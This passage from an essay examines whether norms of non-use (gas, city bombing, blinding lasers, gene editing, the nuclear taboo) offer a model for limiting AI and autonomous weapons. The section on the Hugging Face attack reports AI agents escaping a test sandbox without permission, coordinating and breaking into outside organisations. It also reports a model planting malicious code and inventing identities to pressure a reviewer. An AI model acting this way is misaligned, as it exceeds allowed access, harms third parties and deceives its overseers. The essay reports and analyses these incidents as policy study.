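Germany and Britain could both retaliate with gas, and fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint between them in the Second World War. Price accepts that this fear was largely what kept Hitler from using gas on the battlefield, although his regime was murdering people in gas chambers at the time. But fear of retaliation does not explain why neither side used even a little gas. Schelling argued in 1960 that "no gas" is a simple limit, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where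 and in what circumstances. For the same reason, he thought zero was the only obvious limit on nuclear weapons.

Timing also helped. Price wonders whether Britain would have used gas against a German invasion, and whether the United States would have used it if fighting on the Pacific islands had lasted another year or two. An American general thought gas was the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves, and Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's loathing of it.

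The reasons for this restraint mattered less as the years passed. When American senators debated Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, some remarked that even Hitler had not used it, so it must be particularly bad. They were treating restraint that came mostly from fear as evidence that gas was wicked. Price adds that because armies have seldom used gas, civilians have never grown used to it as they have to bombs, so each attack provokes the kind of horror that usually greets a new weapon. Schelling thought that a tradition gains value with age, and this happened with gas as well as nuclear weapons, although the resulting stigma is closer to what Tannenwald describes.

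### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s and suffered little for it at the time. The Reagan administration, which preferred Iraq to Iran, played the attacks down. Price uses this case to argue that violations of a norm will become routine unless somebody upholds it after a breach. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention then banned making and possessing the weapons as well as using them. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes a pattern in which the Geneva Protocol repeatedly failed to prevent gas attacks and governments jointly renewed their commitment each time. This gives governments slightly too much credit, since the end of the Cold War also made the 1993 treaty much easier to conclude.

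In August 2013 the Syrian army killed more than 1,400 people outside Damascus with the nerve agent sarin, according to Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. More than 100,000 people had already died in the war, mostly from conventional weapons, without bringing the United States to the point of attacking. After the sarin attack, President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria avoided them by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreeing to give up its stockpile. The episode clearly shows Tannenwald's permissive effect, since outside governments were alarmed by the chemical attack but had tolerated far more killing with other weapons.

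Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared 26 sites, but its forces kept using sarin and chlorine, most notoriously at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the United States fired missiles at Syrian bases in response. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors the convention, suspended Syria's voting rights after it missed a 90-day deadline for full disclosure (Al-Bab, 2025). After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened more sites to inspectors. Associated Press (2026) reported that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and that the organisation suspected there were about a hundred undeclared sites. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that Syrian officials have arrested 18 suspects, several of them former major generals.

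The German political scientist Frank Sauer argues that a norm begins to erode when others accept a violation or dispute the rule, not merely when someone breaks it. In *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use* (Hahn, Scouras and colleagues, 2020), the proceedings of a Johns Hopkins University workshop, he cites chemical weapons use in Syria as a violation that did not erode the norm. Consistent with this, Assad's government denied the 2013 attack and blamed the rebels instead of claiming a right to use sarin. But a norm can survive as a standard of judgment and still protect very few people, as in Syria, where chemical attacks continued for years even though nearly every government endorsed the ban.

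Price also notes that the great powers now have an interest in maintaining the stigma against gas. Around 1900, people feared gas as a future weapon of the great powers, but a century later it had become a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons among states that had none. Because the great powers have better weapons, they have good reason to treat gas as disgraceful.

### The bombing of cities

The same governments that kept gas off the battlefields of Europe bombed one another's cities on an enormous scale. The Hague conference of 1899 had also banned bombing from the air, forbidding for five years the dropping of explosives "from balloons or by other new methods of a similar nature" (Putney, *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aeroplanes could fly, and several great powers declined to sign.

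A 1907 rule protected towns that were "not defended", but once aircraft could fly over defences, it was unclear which towns qualified. A draft code of 1922–23 would have forbidden bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted it. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 considered abolishing all aerial bombing but failed to do so, partly because Britain wanted to keep bombing rebels in its colonies. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm was stuck in the first stage, emergence.

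Opponents of the prohibition on bombing civilians also made moral arguments. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *'The most humane of all weapons'*, studied what officers and commentators said about air power between the world wars. Many airmen argued that bombing civilians was more ethical because it would end wars quickly or deter governments from starting them. Defenders of nuclear deterrence later made similar arguments.

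On the first day of the Second World War, Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft bombed Warsaw within weeks and Rotterdam the following May. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London, apparently because they had lost their way. British aircraft attacked Berlin the next night, and by September the Germans were bombing London deliberately. The British had found that their bombers could not survive over Germany in daylight and could hardly hit anything smaller than a city at night. A 1941 study found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. By early 1942 Britain had made breaking German civilian morale an official objective. Goddard and Larkin estimate that British and American bombing killed over 600,000 people in Germany, which is at the high end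 of the estimates.

In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) use this collapse to judge the nuclear taboo. They expect norms that rest mainly on moral logic and norms that rest mainly on strategic logic to differ in how well they last. States that spare cities only so that the enemy will spare theirs lose their reason once the enemy bombs them. Those that think bombing civilians is wrong still have their reason, and are more likely to give way gradually, by persuading themselves that a particular raid is an exception. The restraint of 1939 broke mostly in the first way, within about a year. Gibbons and Lieber conclude that nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts think.

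The collapse of restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War is a serious warning for Schelling's account, in which states value non-use for what it gets them. But the comparison somewhat overstates the danger. Aircraft had bombed cities in the First World War and colonial villages afterwards, so in 1939 there was no long record of restraint to lose. Violations were also hard to identify. A bomb that missed a railway yard and hit a street might have been an accident, a careless attack or the start of a new policy, and the other side had to guess which. The line against gas was clearer, because a crew that got lost on the way to a factory would not release mustard gas by mistake.

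That contrast supports Schelling's case but does not prove it. The same enemies in the same war kept to the clear limit on gas but not to the blurred one on bombing. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributed much of the difference to what armed forces had prepared for. The Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing, while most soldiers disliked gas and had not planned to depend on it. A norm that requires a military service to give up its main purpose is likely to fail, however clear the limit is.

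The norm against bombing civilians came back after 1945, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions wrote it into law. According to Goddard and Larkin, American air officers adopted a doctrine of precision bombing in the 1930s, partly because new bombsights made it look possible, and defended it with their critics' language about sparing civilians. This made the norm respectable inside the air force, but changed the test from whether civilians died to whether the crews had aimed at something else. By that test, an air force can kill many civilians without breaking the rule. Armed forces accept a norm more easily when they help write it, but the version they accept may forbid much less.

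### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of such weapons. No army had yet used them in battle. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) repeats a claim that this was the first time governments had outlawed an inhumane weapon before its use. The 1899 gas declaration arguably did so earlier, but it did not hold, while the laser ban has.

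The narrow definition in the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons made agreement easier. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and leaves alone surgical lasers and the range-finders and target markers that armies already relied on, even if one of these blinds somebody by accident. Campaigners could also describe young men coming home blind for life without explaining any physics. Armies gave up very little, since they could usually shoot a soldier who was close enough to blind. The Pentagon cancelled a laser rifle programme at about the time of the agreement.

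Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons as evidence that governments can restrict emerging technology without harming its peaceful uses. The protocol supports that claim, but critics such as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof have objected that it is poor evidence that governments will give up a weapon they badly want. Since 1995 no army has faced a war that blinding lasers would have helped it to win, so nobody knows how strong the norm is. Governments have given up little by signing and keeping the protocol. The same seemed true of the 1899 declaration against asphyxiating gas until 1915, when Germany used chlorine at Ypres.

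### Cloning and edited babies

Bans on human reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing forbid certain ways of making a child. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. That November, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, declared that states should not permit the reproductive cloning of human beings, and in 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature. Dozens of countries passed laws against it. The prohibition spread in something like a cascade, with hardly any campaign beforehand.

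Attempts to agree on a worldwide treaty against human cloning failed because governments disagreed about how much to ban. Nearly all of them opposed cloning babies, but some, including the United States, insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, and others refused. After several years of argument, the UN General Assembly settled in 2005 for a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34. By insisting on the broader ban, its supporters lost the chance of a binding ban on cloning babies.

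Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though a company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have done so and never produced evidence. But this record resembles the laser case, because most cloned animals die before birth or soon after, few people want a cloned child, and those who want children have other ways to have them.

Heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that can pass to later generations, is a better test because a scientist broke the norm against it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists at a conference in Hong Kong, where he defended the work, condemned it almost unanimously. His university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later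 made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it.

By Sauer's standard, this was a violation without erosion, and it probably strengthened the norm. The norm's strength was not the only reason. The experiment was careless, the parents could have avoided passing on HIV by ordinary means, and the scientist had neither a government nor a public on his side. A violation that cured a terrible disease would have been much harder to condemn. Gene editing in a private clinic is also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, and the world found out only because a journalist discovered the trial's paperwork and the scientist was eager to announce his results.

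The organisers of an international summit in 2023 called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", mainly because no one had shown it to be safe. A norm based on safety weakens as the technique improves, just as an objection to nuclear weapons based on civilian deaths weakens as the weapons become more precise. People who think that altering future generations is wrong in itself would still object, but they are only some of the ban's supporters. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe. Sauer thinks this sort of open challenge damages a norm more than a secret breach does.

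### Repairing a norm after a breach

The responses to gas and city bombing bear on what should happen if a state uses a nuclear weapon. Doyle (2022), in *Preserving the nuclear taboo after a nuclear first-use event*, argues that a nuclear reply would destroy the taboo, and that only a mixture of diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures could restore it. He presented an early version of this argument at the Johns Hopkins workshop, using an imagined North Korean attack on American bases in East Asia. If American nuclear strikes persuaded North Korea to stop, it would stop out of fear. This would restore deterrence, but it would not convince anyone that nuclear use is abhorrent, and it would show that the United States also regarded the weapons as a legitimate tool of policy.

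One objection is that the taboo applies mainly to first use, so retaliation does not break it. Sauer, who broadly agrees with Doyle, doubts that the distinction would matter much afterwards. North Korea's attack would look like the act of an outcast, while an American reply would suggest that respectable governments could use nuclear weapons too. But he also expected a president offered a nuclear option after such an attack to take it.

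The workshop's participants considered four scenarios, comparing the reply they thought most likely with the one that would do least harm to the taboo. In one, North Korea, fearing an American attempt to overthrow its government, fired five nuclear weapons at Japan, South Korea and Guam. Participants expected the United States to reply with both nuclear and conventional weapons, but thought a conventional invasion approved by the UN would do the taboo less harm. In the other three scenarios they expected a non-nuclear reply. Hahn and colleagues, who organised the workshop, thought the participants had assumed too easily that conventional attacks would work in time and that the UN would approve them.

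Some participants defended a nuclear reply by arguing that fresh horror might revive the taboo. Hahn and colleagues considered whether a taboo needs an occasional violation to remind people why it exists, and noted that the first attack would already have done so. Their most useful suggestion is that the world should see any first use as a military and political failure. Schelling worried about a use that succeeded, so his account and Doyle's lead to nearly the same advice on this point.

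The older cases mostly support Doyle. Britain retaliated in kind against gas in 1915 and bombing in 1940, and each time restraint on that weapon disappeared. When Assad used sarin, other governments responded with missiles, inspectors and diplomatic punishment, and no other army concluded that sarin was acceptable. But the gas that armies stockpiled for retaliation also helped deter gas warfare from 1939 to 1945, and that record of non-use later strengthened the stigma. Doyle separates fear from abhorrence more sharply than this history supports. Restraint that began as fear turned into something closer to a taboo, although this took decades and considerable luck.

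### Does a ban need a first use?

| Case | Had people seen it used first? | Where the line lay | What followed a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gas, 1899** | No | Gas shells, in wars among the parties | Retaliation in kind, and the ban collapsed |
| **Gas, 1925** | Yes, on a vast scale | Any use in war | Varied from almost nothing (Iraq) to air strikes and disarmament (Syria) |
| **Bombing cities** | Yes | Unclear: "undefended" towns, then civilians | Reprisals and collapse, then a weaker rule after 1945 |
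| **Blinding lasers, 1995** | No | Lasers meant to blind permanently | No known crossing |
| **Reproductive cloning** | Only in animals | Making a cloned child | No known crossing |
| **Heritable genome editing** | No | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Condemnation, prison and stricter law |

Governments can ban a technology before its first visible use. They did so with gas shells, blinding lasers and human reproductive cloning, and they agreed quickly because hardly anyone had a stake in the technology yet. The laser and cloning bans have held, but few people have wanted to break them. The 1899 declaration against gas shells is the only one of these early bans that a great power had a strong reason to break, and it failed within a year of the start of the First World War.

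A weapon's first use is not sufficient to produce a prohibition either. Millions of people saw or read about the bombing of cities in the 1930s, and worse bombing followed in the Second World War. After 1918 many of the men who knew gas best considered it an acceptable weapon, and most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima. Using a weapon shows people how it harms its victims, but it also shows generals how it can help them, so critics have to persuade others that the harm matters more. In 1925 the critics of gas could build on an existing law and an old disgust at poison, and no one could break a ban on gas by mistake. The critics of bombing opposed a weapon that every air force wanted, and a lost pilot could break a ban on bombing cities by accident.

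Finnemore and Sikkink's stages usefully describe how support spreads, but the number of governments that back a ban is weak evidence of whether it will hold. The 1899 gas declaration collapsed despite its signatures, while the tradition of nuclear non-use has lasted for decades although no nuclear state has signed a general treaty against use. The number of governments that agree to a rule seems to matter less than how much they would gain by breaking it and whether the others would notice.

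## What would count as the first use of AI?

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has named an act involving AI that most governments would consider equivalent. Nuclear use was a workable line because it differed in kind from other attacks, it was visible at once, everyone knew who had done it, the weapon had a single purpose in war, and people came to share a horror of it. AI as a whole has none of these properties in full, though some possible uses of it come closer.

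### The five properties

A bomb either sets off a nuclear explosion or it doesn't, so a limit of zero needs no explaining, even to an enemy. AI capability has no such zero, because each new model is somewhat better than the last at writing software or planning an attack. Governments that wanted a limit have had to pick a number. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the European Union's AI Act set its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25, a tenth as much. Either number is defensible, so neither is a focal point, just as a limit of two kilotons would not be. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

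Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, group AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. If they are right, asking for the first use of AI is a bit like asking for the first use of electricity, a question whose answer nobody feels strongly about. Many people do feel strongly about particular uses of electricity, such as governments' use of the electric chair.

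Seismometers, satellites and radiation sensors would pick up a nuclear explosion almost anywhere on Earth. Large AI projects also leave traces, because they need buildings full of chips and enormous amounts of electricity, but an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Lin (2025) thinks governments are unlikely to agree on limits for AI in nuclear weapons systems, because checking compliance would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

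Sixteen hours after the Hiroshima bombing in August 1945, the White House announced that an American aircraft had dropped an atomic bomb. Today only nine states could launch a nuclear weapon, and a missile's track would usually show which of them had done it. AI has far more owners. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. They add that very little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and that removing its safeguards is cheap. Suppose a criminal downloads such a model, removes its safeguards and uses rented computers in another country to attack a hospital. The criminal is guilty, but a norm against the first use of AI might also have to cover the developer, the firm that rented out the computers and the governments that allowed this.

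Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military uses, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, as the long dispute over Iran's enrichment plants shows, but a nuclear attack is still nothing like running a power station. By contrast, a model that writes a company's marketing emails and then propaganda for a foreign intelligence service is doing nearly the same thing both times.

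Many people fear AI, but they fear different things. Some worry about losing their jobs, some about faked videos, some about machines that hunt soldiers, and some about human extinction. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths, so people have no shared images of horror and do not agree on what to forbid.

These properties do not matter equally. Governments banned blinding lasers before anybody had seen the victims, so shared horror is not essential, at least when few armies want the weapon. A material can also have other uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows it for peaceful purposes and forbids it as a weapon. The failure of the rules on bombing cities suggests that having a breach everyone can recognise matters much more.

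### A breach that nobody notices

The earlier example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A president who broke the tradition of non-use gained 10 units but added an expected future loss of 171, as long as other governments learned of the breach. Suppose that a government's breach now involves AI, that the other numbers stay the same, and that others notice only 5% of the time. The expected loss falls to 0.05 × 171, or about 8.6 units, less than the gain of 10, so the government benefits overall. The break-even chance of detection is 10 ÷ 171, or about 5.8%.

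Inspectors who caught only one cheat in ten would make restraint worthwhile for a government that counted the whole loss. A government that expected to bear a tenth of the loss would count 17.1 units, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 58% (10 ÷ 17.1). Companies probably expect to bear a smaller share than governments do, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and the public bears the rest.

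The model leaves out several things that would change the answer. A forbidden project might take years and bring no gain until the end. If others had a 5% chance of noticing it each year, the chance over five years would be about 23% (1 − 0.95^5), and the expected loss would rise to roughly 39 units, or a little less because some of it would come later. People working on a secret project may also tell a journalist, and some leaders would refuse to cheat even if they were sure of getting away with it.

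Other omissions make the problem worse. A secret breach might be dangerous in itself, for example if the forbidden system escaped its developers' control. Others might notice a possible breach and then spend months arguing about whether it was one. And when breaches are hard to see, an apparently clean record offers little reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival is cheating, and then sees no sign of it for a year. If cheats escape notice 95% of the time, it should still put the chance at about 49%. By contrast, after a year without a nuclear explosion, a government can be sure that no rival used a nuclear weapon that year. Schelling's tradition could gain value with age only because each government could see that the others had kept to it.

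### What Hiroshima did, and when

Many people who want limits on AI say that the technology has not yet had its Hiroshima. A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, argues that AI has not had a moment like the atomic bombings, when fear turned into political action. Politicians therefore have to win support for controls while the danger still looks abstract, according to the essay, which adds that waiting for such a moment would be too dangerous.

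Fear of the bomb spread quickly in 1945. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that within days of the bombing the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for a powerful international body to control the bomb, and that *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller. But governments never created the body Kirchwey wanted. Klyman and Piliero call nuclear governance a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the response was long delayed. Eisenhower's administration was still treating the bomb as a usable weapon ten years later, and the taboo took shape mainly through later protests against fallout.

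In 1985, forty years after the bombing, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist whose hope about Hiroshima Schelling quoted, asked whether the world was seeing its gradual "sanctification", by which he meant that it was gaining something like the religious force of a Bible story. That summer's demonstrations and press coverage reminded him of a major religious holiday. He admitted that he could not prove Hiroshima was being sanctified, but he thought it one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era. If Weinberg was right, Hiroshima has the meaning it has today partly because survivors, campaigners and governments commemorated it every August.

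Hiroshima also helped the later prohibition by showing people what to fear and which act had caused it. An AI disaster might not make either clear. If an attack by AI agents shut down a country's hospitals for a week and thousands of patients died, some people would want to ban AI from hacking, others would want to ban the open release of models, and others would blame the hospitals for running old software. People could be as horrified as they were in 1945 and still not agree on what nobody must ever do again.

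Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, is pessimistic for another reason. The British think tank Chatham House has argued that governments will coordinate on AI only after a major crisis, and he considers even this too hopeful. He thinks competition between companies for profit and between the United States and China for power could prevent a common response even after a catastrophe. The nuclear record is partial evidence against this view, since a tradition of non-use formed even though Washington and Moscow were fierce rivals. But private firms were not competing to sell nuclear weapons to the public, whereas they are competing to sell AI.

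### Other problems with the analogy

Some of the people who most often compare AI to nuclear weapons are building it. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees. The comparison, according to the essay, makes nuclear control look more successful than it was. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up largely because of the cost, and Israel bombed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons anyway.

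Most of this history concerns who has nuclear weapons, and many proposals for AI copy that focus. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with adequate regulation could own powerful chips. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has called for inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is not itself a weapon and has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, and it may be close enough to help, since Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. But chips matter most while a company is training a model. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report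 on the Foreign Affairs essay, points out that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model once it is trained.

These criticisms are much weaker against a norm about use. The tradition of non-use never depended on keeping the bomb away from everyone, and it survived while the number of nuclear states rose from one to nine, though it would be harder to sustain if millions of people had the bomb.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of a few AI companies, who can release models that might eventually harm millions. She thinks the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company executives answer to investors. She also notes that governments guard nuclear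 weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This matters for first use because a government can hardly ask a rival to respect a limit that its own companies are free to ignore. However, American officials planned for nuclear first use for decades while the tradition of non-use held, so an international norm can form before a country's domestic rules are in order.

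### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a program that works through a long task with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents on a computer-security task in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have had no connection to the internet. Gibbons recounts that the agents set up a message board without permission, formed teams, escaped through a weakness in the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face for information they needed to finish the task. She writes of tens of thousands of agents, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found about 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

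Other laboratories soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Foreign Affairs essay also lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models got out of their test environments. Garton Ash describes a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person reviewing it.

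Experts and politicians reacted strongly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026), and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). More than a thousand insiders from leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei repeated the call in a September essay, and several of his competitors agreed. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, took the sudden agreement as a bad sign, because he thinks rational decisions become least likely when everyone starts talking about an issue.

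The attack fails most of the tests for a first use, though. It was hard to see. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. Anthropic's breaches stayed out of public view for up to three months, until the company chose to disclose them. It is also unclear who should count as the attacker, since no one at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. And few people outside the industry felt any effect. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, such incidents probably cannot create lasting political pressure by themselves, because they are remote from most people's lives and have done no large-scale damage.

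The lack of a decision is the most serious of these difficulties. In 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft and dropped four hydrogen bombs near the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields. Nobody concluded that the United States had broken the tradition of non-use, because a tradition of restraint concerns what governments choose to do. The proper response to Palomares was a clean-up and better safety rules. Similarly, the most obvious response to the Hugging Face attack is a rule against testing dangerous agents in environments that leak. Such a rule would be more like aviation safety than a taboo.

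An accident can still help to create a prohibition. The fallout from the Bravo test of 1954 unintentionally reached a Japanese fishing boat, and it did more to turn the public against nuclear weapons than years of argument. But Bravo had victims whom newspapers could name, and protesters already knew what they wanted governments to stop doing. The call to slow AI development is vaguer, since a company can slow down by any amount and say that it has complied. People might also get used to AI incidents, as Schelling feared they would get used to canals dug with nuclear explosives, if every month another company announces that its agents have broken into something.

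### Harms that build up gradually

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, rejects the search for a single catastrophic moment and argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, killing people far from any explosion. The essay argues that AI is already disrupting society in a similarly indirect way, through disinformation, polarising social media, and fake images and recordings that weaken people's shared sense of reality. It warns that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

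Many of the harms that people already attribute to AI, such as polarisation, build up gradually and have no identifiable first use, which explains why they have produced so little that looks like a taboo. A nuclear winter differs because it would start with a nuclear war, so the way to prevent it is to keep to the existing line against nuclear use. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer comparison. Millions of refrigerators and spray cans caused it, and nobody could have named the first one to do harm. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals on a timetable. Gradual harms can therefore lead to strict rules, but these usually limit amounts, which requires measurement and regular revision, and few people would feel disgust at a factory that exceeded its quota by 2%.

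Gradual harm can also strengthen a bright line that people draw somewhere else. Strontium-90 built up slowly in milk, and no doctor could identify a child whose cancer it had caused. Parents were still alarmed, and they could blame the test explosions, which anyone could count. A comparable movement against AI would need to connect AI's slow harms to a visible act that people can demand an end to.

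### Drawing the line at an act

Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can limit behaviour even where they cannot contain a technology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict dangerous manoeuvres by their warships without giving up any ships. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but does not ban rockets. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use hacking to steal intellectual property, though neither agreed to give up his country's ability to hack. The 2015 pledge is the closest example to AI and the least encouraging, since by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Hacking is easy to deny, and a government can also claim it hacked for a permitted purpose, such as ordinary spying.

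The first use of AI could be handing a particular decision to a machine, even if no attack follows. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi affirmed together in November 2024. This line has the simplicity that Schelling looked for. "No machine decides" is easier to agree on than any limit on how capable the machine may be, and it would not need rewriting whenever a better model came out.

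Such a line may be easy to agree on because leaders give up little by accepting it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that they would never have wanted to hand over this decision. The former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* regard the agreement as only a starting point, because AI could enter the warning and planning systems that shape what a leader decides.

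It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a person really made a decision. An officer who has eight seconds to approve a computer's recommendation has formally decided, just like one who spends an hour questioning it. In 2021, UN experts suggested that drones in Libya might have attacked fighters without human direction, but the public evidence did not settle whether a machine had chosen the targets. A rule against handing decisions to machines would mark a difference in kind, whereas a limit on capability marks a difference of degree, but a breach of the rule could easily go unnoticed unless an insider reported it.

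## Could a prohibition form around autonomous weapons?

Campaigners have worked since 2013 for rules on autonomous weapons, and more than 150 governments now vote each year for talks on the subject. Most of these governments have in mind a rule against letting a machine choose whom or what to attack. But armies already let machines make this choice in some situations, and outsiders usually cannot tell when they do.

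### A line inside the software

Warships carry a gun system called Phalanx that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Patriot batteries can fire at aircraft and missiles without human input. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) calls the Harpy probably the best existing example of an autonomous weapon. Some governments tried to keep systems like Phalanx out of the debate by calling them "automatic".

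Much older devices also fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone deciding at that moment to attack, and in 1943 German submarines began firing torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. There is therefore no unbroken record of non-use to protect, like the one Johnson wanted to preserve for nuclear weapons in 1964. A prohibition would have to separate acceptable uses of machine targeting from unacceptable ones, as the rules on gas and bombing tried to do.

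Frank Sauer treats autonomy as a function, and argues that diplomats went wrong at first by trying to define a type of weapon. In an attack, a person or machine finds a target, fixes its position, follows it, selects it and strikes it. A drone that navigates by satellite already does part of the first step alone. The dispute is about automating the last two steps, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the critical functions. Engineers could automate them in almost any weapon, and nobody could tell by inspecting it from the outside.

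A drone might have a camera and software that recognises vehicles, but attack only if an operator presses a button. Deleting the line of code that waits for the button would make it an autonomous weapon without changing its hardware. An army could send this change to ten thousand drones overnight and reverse it before an inspector arrived. Cold War treaties relied on counting missiles, but counting drones would not show which ones were autonomous.

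Human control can also disappear without any change to the code. If one operator supervises twenty drones and each finds a possible target every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. With forty drones, it is three seconds. As drones are added, the operator eventually just approves the machine's choices, but no particular number of drones marks that change.

Autonomous attack shares at most one of the properties that made nuclear use an easy line to draw, a difference in kind from other forms of attack, and that difference is less clear in practice. An autonomous attack is hard to see, and hard to attribute if the drone is cheap and widely sold. The same software also guides legitimate air defence. Many people do find the idea of machines hunting humans horrible, and campaigners can draw on that reaction.

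### Thirteen years in Geneva

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Later that year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments banned blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which governments moved the talks to a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. Germany's foreign ministry called them a politically binding regulation, while Sauer recounts that the campaign complained of progress at "a snail's pace".

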